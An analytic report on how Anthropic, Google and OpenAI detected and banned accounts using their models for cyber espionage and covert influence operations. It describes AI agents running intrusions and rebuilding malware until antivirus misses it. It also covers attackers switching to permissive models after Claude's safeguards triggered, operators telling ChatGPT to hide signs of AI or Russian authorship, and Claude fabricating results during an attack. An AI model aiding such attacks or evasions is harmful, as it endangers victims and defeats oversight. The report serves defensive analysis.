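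On 26 November, three Republican chairmen in Congress requested testimony from Anthropic about the case, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified on 17 December that the attackers had not hacked the company itself or compromised Claude's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

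### The dispute over the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, mainly because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques it described were already familiar. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explained that without indicators, an organisation can't check whether the same group has been inside its network.

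Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations, but a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement would depend on Anthropic to notice the attack and warn it. Companies sometimes withhold indicators to avoid alerting the attackers, but this group presumably knew by November that it had lost its accounts. Anthropic may have responded to the criticism, since its September 2026 threat report has a section for indicators in at least one case.

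The critics also wanted evidence that they could verify. An offensive security specialist known as djnn listed what a threat report normally contains, such as malicious domain names, file fingerprints and the tools used, and found none of it in Anthropic's. The victims of GTG-1002 were not publicly named either, so outsiders could not ask them about the attacks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, which quoted djnn, contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity's report also described a suspected China-linked group using language models, but it included technical indicators that other companies could look for.

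The argument over autonomy is partly about what the 80–90% figure measures. Anthropic applied it to tactical work in its full report but to the whole campaign in its shorter post. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. Including this work would lower Claude's share, though Anthropic has not estimated by how much.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Standard hacking tools already automate a lot of scanning and password testing. Klein's description was more modest than the report's headline claims. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, and said that it still needed a human operator. His estimate is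 probably a better guide to the threat than the percentage, because it describes how much more one operator could do.

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open-weight models, so LeCun was not a neutral judge. But Anthropic does benefit when people believe its models are powerful, and it used the report to argue that Claude's abilities are crucial for cyber defence.

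Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented the campaign. It told victims, authorities and other companies about it, any of whom could have contradicted a false story. Its report also included the embarrassing admissions that spies had used its product to break into networks and that Claude had fabricated results along the way. It is more plausible that Anthropic exaggerated, especially about Claude's degree of autonomy, which only Anthropic had the logs to measure.

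The attribution to China is harder to assess. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of roughly nine to six. He said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. They may instead have wanted the best tool available and expected their cover story to work. Suspected Chinese groups had also used ChatGPT, as in OpenAI's phishing case.

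### How much harm came first

Anthropic disrupted the campaign too late to prevent harm to the organisations that the group had already broken into. The attackers had stolen private data and, in at least one case, created a hidden account so that they could return. Anthropic also found evidence that they had passed their access on to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder who has another way into a network. For these victims, the notification was probably more valuable than the ban, if it came in time for them to find and close the hidden access.

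The benefit to the other targets, perhaps 25 of them, is uncertain. The group may not have attacked some of them yet, in which case the bans could count as pre-emption. Attacks on others may have failed. Murray suggests that Claude's unreliability might explain the low success rate, which would not be a result of Anthropic's intervention. Anthropic has not published how many targets fall into each category.

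The speed of the intrusions also made the response harder. Claude needed only hours for the main stages of an intrusion, so the group could have completed several more from any account that stayed open during the ten-day investigation. Anthropic reduced this risk by banning accounts one by one. Waiting until it understood the whole campaign would have been much more dangerous here than in the hospital example, where the emails were still drafts.

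The bans also left the group with its framework, which had taken the most human effort to build. Adapting it to another company's model or an open-weight one would have taken some work, but the hacking tools were freely available and the protocol connecting them was an open standard. Anthropic couldn't see whether the group did this. By the time of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), however, the approach had spread to every class of threat actor Anthropic investigated.

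## How attackers changed in the following year: 832 banned accounts and a Russian group

The GTG-1002 campaign was unusual, so it is a poor guide to what most attackers do with AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that attackers used Claude mostly to prepare attacks, but riskier uses became more common over the year.

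### How the study worked

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts. The company banned more than 832 accounts for cyber misuse that year, but Guru and colleagues kept only the 832 with enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in each summary and matched them to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue sorts techniques under 14 tactics, which roughly follow the stages of an attack. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

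Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how dangerous the user seemed, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or potential impact was. They added these factors, whereas security teams often multiply them, which makes the whole score zero if any factor is zero. Multiplying would give a zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, even though a developer wants to find that person early. The drawback of adding is that an account can score high even if its attack was unlikely to succeed.

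### What the attackers used Claude for

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to another inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was nearly as good a marker of a high-risk user.

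This is fairly encouraging for a developer that wants to pre-empt attacks, because much of the misuse happens while the attacker is still preparing. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that the preparation takes place on attackers' own machines, where the eventual victims can't see it. The AI developer may be the only party able to notice it.

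A user's skill was a poor guide to how many techniques they used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because its framework linked the techniques into one largely automatic attack. ATT&CK had no category for this, and Anthropic has been discussing possible additions with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue.

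### How much of the rise was real

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that attackers were moving towards more dangerous work, including live operations inside victims' networks.

The techniques changed little compared with the jump in risk scores. The median number per account was 16 in both halves. Account discovery, which usually means listing the users of a network after breaking in, became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. Both changes fit the researchers' explanation.

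The sample is also biased. It includes only people whom Anthropic caught, so it misses those who hid their activity well and anyone who used another company's model or an open-weight one. Keeping only accounts with plenty of detail probably favoured heavy users, since someone banned after a few requests leaves little to classify.

Changes in detection are a bigger problem for the comparison over time. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 about halfway through the study and then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. If the new classifiers were better at finding live intrusions, riskier accounts would have made up a larger share of bans even without any change in attackers' behaviour. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The classifiers also fed into the risk scores, so improving them could have affected both which accounts entered the sample and how those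 accounts scored.

Among the banned accounts, there were about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and nearly 1.3 in the second, an increase by a factor of about two and a half. If the mix of attackers and the scoring had stayed the same, Anthropic would have needed to become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, though not an impossible one, so at least some of the rise is probably real.

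The findings have little outside confirmation. Verizon included some of them in its 2026 data breach report, but Anthropic supplied the analysis. The study also can't establish how many successful attacks depended on AI. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures".

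Anthropic used the findings to update its classifiers and expand its probes. It also began blocking some requests to its most capable models in real time, including those for ransomware development and mass data theft. Security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack can apply for access through a verification programme.

### GTG-20006 and its self-repairing malware

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, used AI at every stage of its work, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

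The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and think tanks. It was especially interested in military drones. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. The group also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

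AI agents handled much of the routine work. For phishing, they researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for successful compromises. They also ran commands on some victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks under the operators' direction. They organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' written instructions.

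The group had also automated its response to antivirus software. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified, rebuilt and rechecked the malware until it went undetected. The group then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. Some of the malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so new detection rules might never reach them.

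In its account of the case, Anthropic does not say how it discovered the operation, when the group began using Claude, how long the rebuilding loop ran or how long a single rebuild took. It says only that it disrupted every operation in the report, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. The report covers disruptions from December 2025 to August 2026, so the date of this one is known only to within about eight months.

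The disruption clearly came after serious harm. Microsoft's researchers had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, which gives that part of the account some independent support. The evidence for how the agents divided the work comes only from Anthropic.

### When a malware signature still helps

Security products recognise a lot of malware by its signature, a known pattern in the file. Once defenders learned to recognise spies' tools, the spies used to have to put real effort into developing new ones. Anthropic argues that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted the burden back onto defenders, because a capable attacker can rebuild malware faster than defenders can produce and distribute new signatures.

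A simple model helps test the claim. Suppose defenders take time *D* to discover a new version of malware and install a signature for it on most computers. The attackers then take time *R* to notice, rebuild the malware and deploy the replacement. If this cycle repeats, the malware works during each *D* and is blocked during each *R*, so the signature blocks the attackers for *R* / (*D* + *R*) of the time. The times below are hypothetical.

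| Defenders' time to detect and install a signature | Attackers' time to rebuild | Share of time blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10 days | 67% |
| 5 days | 1 day | 17% |
| 5 days | 1 hour | Under 1% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |

If defenders take five days, cutting the rebuild from ten days to an hour makes the signature almost worthless against this attacker. Defenders can recover much of the benefit, but only by cutting their own time from days to hours. Anthropic has not published GTG-20006's rebuild time, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table best describes the group.

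The model assumes that attackers need working malware for a long time, as spies usually do, but some thefts finish before defenders could publish anything. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes two cases that Microsoft investigated, both involving ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to run attacks. In one, a Chinese state-aligned group called Storm-0940 went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. In the other, an agent went from searching public code for login secrets to stealing data in five minutes.

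Defenders are often much slower. In an ARTEX intrusion at the security company Barracuda, the attack reached about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. A signature published the next day cannot prevent a five-minute theft, but it can help earlier victims discover the break-in, and it can protect later targets if the attacker reuses the tool.

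Signatures also remain useful against the many attackers who don't have an automatic rebuilding system. To detect those who do, defenders can look for behaviour instead of particular files or addresses. Microsoft found that ARTEX users change their network addresses to get past simple blocking rules, but that their behaviour is harder to disguise. By default, ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests, retries quickly and jumps between stages of an attack at machine speed, which all stand out in a network's records.

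The rebuilding loop works only if the attacker finds out that a product has detected the malware, so defenders who watch an intruder quietly may keep their advantage for longer. GTG-20006's loop also relied on Claude, so Anthropic could interrupt it by closing the accounts, at least until the group adapted the loop to another model.

Anthropic's claim is therefore convincing for signatures used on their own, which is how the company framed part of its argument, but much weaker for detection in general. A defender that recognises how an intruder behaves can make the attacker redesign the operation, which is probably more work than rebuilding a file.

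### What Google found in September and November

Google can see how attackers use AI because it runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. With an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions, the attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials.

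Even so, Google had not yet seen anyone use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it had found of attackers automating both the discovery and exploitation of software flaws without a human in the loop.

The evidence came from an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent. The framework analyzed software patches to find the flaws they fixed, then wrote and launched attacks on those flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The server also held data stolen from victims. A comment in one of its files referred to a "pilot", so the operator may have been at an early stage.

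It is less certain how much harm exploit_agent did. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not disclose how many victims there were or explicitly establish that one of the framework's own attacks had led to the stolen data. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying that the attacker had used AI to automate the whole process of gaining unauthorised access to organisations. She may have seen evidence that Google left out of the report.

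The September and November findings are compatible. Google could have found a new case in the weeks between them, and exploit_agent automated the break-in but not every stage of an attack. In November, Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Some press coverage of a first autonomous cyberattack did not clearly distinguish an automated break-in from a fully autonomous attack.

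Google's analysts were more consistent about speed. In September their chief analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that criminals would favour attacks "faster than we can respond to" (*We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). In November he added that most attackers were still exploiting known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). If he is right, ordinary precautions such as installing updates still work, but organisations have less time to take them.

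Google also disabled assets associated with a Chinese-linked espionage group that had used Gemini to design a framework for observing a target, reasoning about it and choosing the next action. At that point, the group had only tried to build the framework. Unlike the action against GTG-20006, this looks like pre-emption, although Google could not necessarily see the group's work with other models.

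Google disrupted several other campaigns described in September by disabling accounts and other assets, according to SecurityBrief. In November it again reported disabling accounts and projects linked to misuse, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Closing accounts has a limited effect on a framework like exploit_agent, which was connected to models from several developers and to models running locally.

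### The spread of ARTEX

ARTEX became the best-known of these frameworks within a few months. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers began using it within weeks. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to breach a South Korean finance company. The developer denied involvement and withdrew the code, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

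Withdrawing the code had little visible effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that by late November the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants, and that several Chinese and North Korean state groups had adopted the tool. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November, more than three months after the first release. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the attacks on South Korean financial institutions alone exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

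ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so its users must connect one. This gives AI developers a chance to intervene, but attackers can easily change models. Researchers at the security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had accidentally left their databases open to the internet. Most used Chinese models, and three had American ones. The researchers saw safeguards activate only for an operator using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026).

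Developers can rarely observe displacement this directly. The safeguards denied the attacker a strong model but did not end the attack. Claude's safeguards don't always deny attackers even the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that CrowdStrike found the attacker in the South Korean campaign had used Claude alongside ARTEX.

More automation did not always mean more successful attacks. In one cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined, the operator set 292 objectives and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages without further prompting. The operator earned nothing, and the agents sometimes mistook ordinary server responses for successful thefts. Claude had made similar errors in the GTG-1002 campaign.

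Attackers can accept a high failure rate if each attempt takes few resources. CrowdStrike reported that VAPOR PANDA, a Chinese-linked group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person guiding the agents at key points. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. Although nine is a small fraction of the targets, that many intrusions in 11 days would be a heavy workload for a team of investigators.

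For now, this volume of activity also makes the attacks easier to spot. Google has introduced detection rules that look for ARTEX's behaviour and the amount of traffic it produces. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security. It warned, however, that defenders may lose this advantage once developers design frameworks to be stealthy.

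## Covert influence operations that OpenAI banned

In a covert influence operation, people try to sway public opinion or politics while hiding their identity or aims. Propaganda has to be public to be of any use, unlike a hack, which the victim can keep secret. An investigator at an AI developer can therefore search the web for a phrase from someone's ChatGPT conversation and see where it appeared.

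OpenAI first reported on these operations in detail in May 2024. It described five, none of which reached many people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda*. By October 2026 it was dealing with a Russian operation that politicians in several countries had publicly commented on, and an Iranian one that had placed almost 100 articles with online publications.

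### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the reach of most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and later joined OpenAI as a principal investigator.

"Breakout" means content has spread beyond the accounts that planted it to real people elsewhere. The rating depends on how far the content spread, not on its volume or whether it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI has published examples of every level except the highest.

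| Category | How far the content spread | An operation that OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | A Chinese-linked network that criticised US tariffs |
| 2 | Several platforms, little or no breakout | "Nine—emdash Line", a Chinese-linked network that posted about the South China Sea |
| 3 | Several platforms and real communities on them | The International Burke Institute, a Russian-promoted group of supposed experts |
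| 4 | Mainstream media | The articles of Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation |
| 5 | Public comment by politicians or other prominent people | Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

In October 2024, OpenAI put Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, in Category 3, mainly because several British websites appeared to have agreed to "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the operation's rating to Category 2.

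The scale also records the furthest point an operation reached, which may be far from its typical result. One well-placed story can put an operation in Category 4 or 5 even if almost everything else it published went unread.

### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who is now prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the plan was to spread negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. The model refused to help, and the user stopped.

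At the end of the month the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead. The status report covered all of the six topics except Inner Mongolia. It also listed hashtags that the team claimed to have launched, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont".

That phrase was rare enough for OpenAI's investigators to search for, and they found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes on the plan's themes. Many of the accounts were created in the same few weeks. In November, accounts began posting the same memes with a more idiomatic version of the phrase. One YouTube channel put both versions on the same video, which suggests that the original operators had corrected their Japanese.

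Few people saw any of this. By late November no version of the YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the investigators were probably looking at what was left.

There is therefore good evidence that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, but less evidence about which models, if any, replaced it. OpenAI found no sign that its own models had produced the posts. Four of the five cartoons on one Pixiv account were labelled as AI-generated, so the operators probably used someone else's image model. The user also claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was not specifically about the Takaichi campaign.

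The account was evidently still open about two weeks after the refusal. OpenAI has not explained whether it was already watching the user or had not noticed. If it had banned the account immediately, it would not have received the status report or the hashtag that led to the rest of the campaign.

Other reports by the same user described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party. One report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI found public evidence matching several of the claims. The user described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. The same words were the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. The user also described faking the death of a dissident, Jie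 Lijian. In 2023, Voice of America's Chinese service had reported that false obituaries and pictures of gravestones were circulating that August.

OpenAI has not published the date of the ban, but if these matches are right, the wider effort was at least two years old by then. OpenAI also gave the operation no Breakout rating. It did badly by the usual measures. According to one status report, fewer than 150 of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. But harassment only needs to reach its target, and the user claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up entirely. The Breakout scale was built to measure audiences, so it doesn't capture that effect.

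### Dark Clark, the Russian front in Latin America

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned Dark Clark, its name for a cluster of accounts run from Russia. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) explains that the operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

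The operation included a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, the operators used her name to hire and pay real researchers, and OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the centre had published. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

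Most of the operation's content did not come from OpenAI's models; the centre's employees interviewed experts and wrote much of the material themselves. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the operators' workload, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake recordings, but mostly to write reports to their superiors.

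Those reports gave the investigators their best leads. Some discussed salaries and decisions to hire or fire staff, which persuaded OpenAI that the operators controlled the centre rather than just observing it. Others described individual campaigns, which the investigators could compare with news stories, fact-checks and official statements.

In Peru, the operators claimed to have posed as Lima's regional education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era, and many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that a school had held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed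 support for Bandera.

The operators claimed to have used another fake email address to get Ecuadorean schools to hold a ceremony pledging loyalty to the country's president and to Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater. According to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, OpenAI found local media coverage of the episode and a denial by the education ministry. In Bolivia, the operators spread a fake recording in which a water company employee warned of a state of emergency and a cut in La Paz's water supply, and the government issued a denial.

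OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 because of evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. None of the operations OpenAI had previously disrupted ranked above Category 4. If Poland had adopted the entry ban, there would have been a case for Category 6.

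The rating is reasonable, but it depends partly on the operators' own account of what they did. Public records can confirm that a school held an event or that a government denied a rumour, but it is much harder to confirm who was responsible. CNA reports that the operators also asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents they had played no part in but could take credit for.

OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a specific group. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for work that others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They may have belonged to Politology or been passing off its work as their own.

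The operation's start date is also uncertain. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of NBC News's coverage, dates the Ecuadorean recruitment hoax to March and the Bolivian recording to May. Dark Clark had therefore been spreading fakes for at least two months before the ban, and the recruitment hoax came about seven months before OpenAI's announcement.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had exposed a different kind of front, the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. AI-written social media posts promoting the institute led investigators to its website, where they checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT had written none of the articles on the site, which was registered in February 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI's report. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*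 (OpenAI, 2026) puts the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

### Bogus Bylines, the Iranian journalists who did not exist

OpenAI announced the Iranian case on the same day as Dark Clark. The operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the US and other Western countries, and used them to pitch articles to online publications. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the US and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft the emails to editors, and write batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

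The investigators searched for the seven personas' bylines and found almost 100 articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of the announcement. The operators may not have used ChatGPT for that whole period.

The personas' social media accounts gave further evidence of where the operation was based. One of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer. X's transparency information showed that his account was connected through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram placed him in Iran, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*. This evidence came from the platforms, so it does not depend on OpenAI's logs.

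OpenAI did not name the publications, but an NPR report carried by KJZZ soon identified Daily Kos, a progressive American site, and Middle East Monitor, based in London. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor. The Daily Kos posts appeared in a community section where anyone can publish without prior review, but the operators had to get their work past an editor at some of the other outlets.

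Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments only Category 2. The comments typically drew single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators' internal reports used a misleading calculation that made these results look better. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, which would give them a reason to exaggerate.

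It is unclear how much difference AI made. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. But an investigation excerpted on the Social Science Research Council's website found a similar operation from before ChatGPT existed, in which at least 19 fake personas placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications within a year. Many of the pieces praised the United Arab Emirates. Each persona averaged about five articles, compared with about 14 for Bogus Bylines. The higher figure might reflect faster writing, or just a few outlets that kept accepting the same authors.

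### Switching models and coming back

OpenAI's bans have often failed to end an operation. The most persistent example is an Iranian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2035. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes a ban on accounts that were generating articles and comments about the American and British elections. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reports a ban on five more accounts, whose output had appeared on sites and profiles tied to Storm-2035 and another Iranian operation. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on Storm-2035 again, under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity".

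These operators returned to OpenAI, which could catch them again. Operators who move to another company are harder to follow. In one such case, OpenAI in 2024 disrupted an operation that it called "A2Z", and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that had been using Claude. OpenAI linked the two to the same actor and credited Anthropic's timely and detailed reporting for the discovery.

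The order of events in the A2Z case doesn't prove that the ban caused the move, although the case is often taken as an example of displacement. The actor may have been using both companies' models all along, as other operators do. One Russian-aligned operator who wrote about Africa asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and later asked it to edit a picture that Gemini had apparently made. Lautman describes invoices that researchers found in July 2026, which show that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

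Some operators also continue after losing access to OpenAI's models. After OpenAI banned the accounts behind Nine—emdash Line, part of the network kept posting on X until reporters at the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found it.

Some operators have also tried to hide their use of AI or their nationality. OpenAI named Nine—emdash Line after the em dashes in the operation's posts, which many people saw as a sign of AI writing. By October 2025, a scam network, probably in Cambodia, was asking ChatGPT to leave out em dashes. The operators promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. These changes may fool readers, but OpenAI has less need for such clues because it can see the instructions to remove them.

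### What the operators lose

A ban does the most damage when the model did work that the operators couldn't easily do themselves, which was mostly not true in these three cases. Dark Clark's operators lost a tool for writing up their work, but they kept their employees, their forged identities and any contacts in the local press. The Chinese user lost a tool for editing status reports. Bogus Bylines probably lost more, because it needed fluent English to get past editors, but plenty of other models can polish an article.

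Difficulty producing text also rarely limits these operations. Nimmo told NPR in 2024 that AI did not solve operators' main problem, which was getting content in front of people in a way that seemed credible (Michigan Public, 2024). In a later case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Closing a ChatGPT account does not affect the followings of these X accounts, which OpenAI concluded probably mattered more than AI's role in writing the tweets.

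When operators use a model to write internal reports, banning them may hurt investigators more than the operators, because investigators lose a source of information. OpenAI had an unusually good view of Dark Clark because the operation's staff kept describing their work to ChatGPT. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that an earlier Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", had used ChatGPT to write a performance review, and that the procedures in the review closely matched what OpenAI saw on social media. These documents have generally been more reliable about methods than results, since the staff who wrote them were trying to impress their bosses.

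Delaying the ban is still risky, as in the hospital example, and investigators gain less by waiting once they have the names of the fronts and personas.

### Publication as a means of disruption

Publishing those names can do damage that a ban can't, because a front depends on its reputation, which takes much longer to replace than a ChatGPT account. A researcher who receives a job offer from the Social Research Center can look it up and learn who was behind it. An editor can search for a contributor's name before accepting an article. Middle East Monitor told NPR that it was reviewing its submissions process and strengthening its safeguards.

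Sharing its findings also lets other companies act where OpenAI can't. After OpenAI passed on its findings about Storm-2035 in 2024, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account was part of an Iranian network. OpenAI shared information about both October 2026 operations with authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Publishing findings also lets outsiders correct mistakes, as VIGINUM did with Stop News. This is useful because much of a company's account is based on logs that nobody else can read.

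The effects are uneven, though. The fake author's posts on Daily Kos were still online when NPR published its story. A high Breakout rating could also help the operators. Operators who search the news for successes to claim would presumably be glad to tell their superiors that OpenAI had ranked their operation as the most far-reaching it had disrupted.

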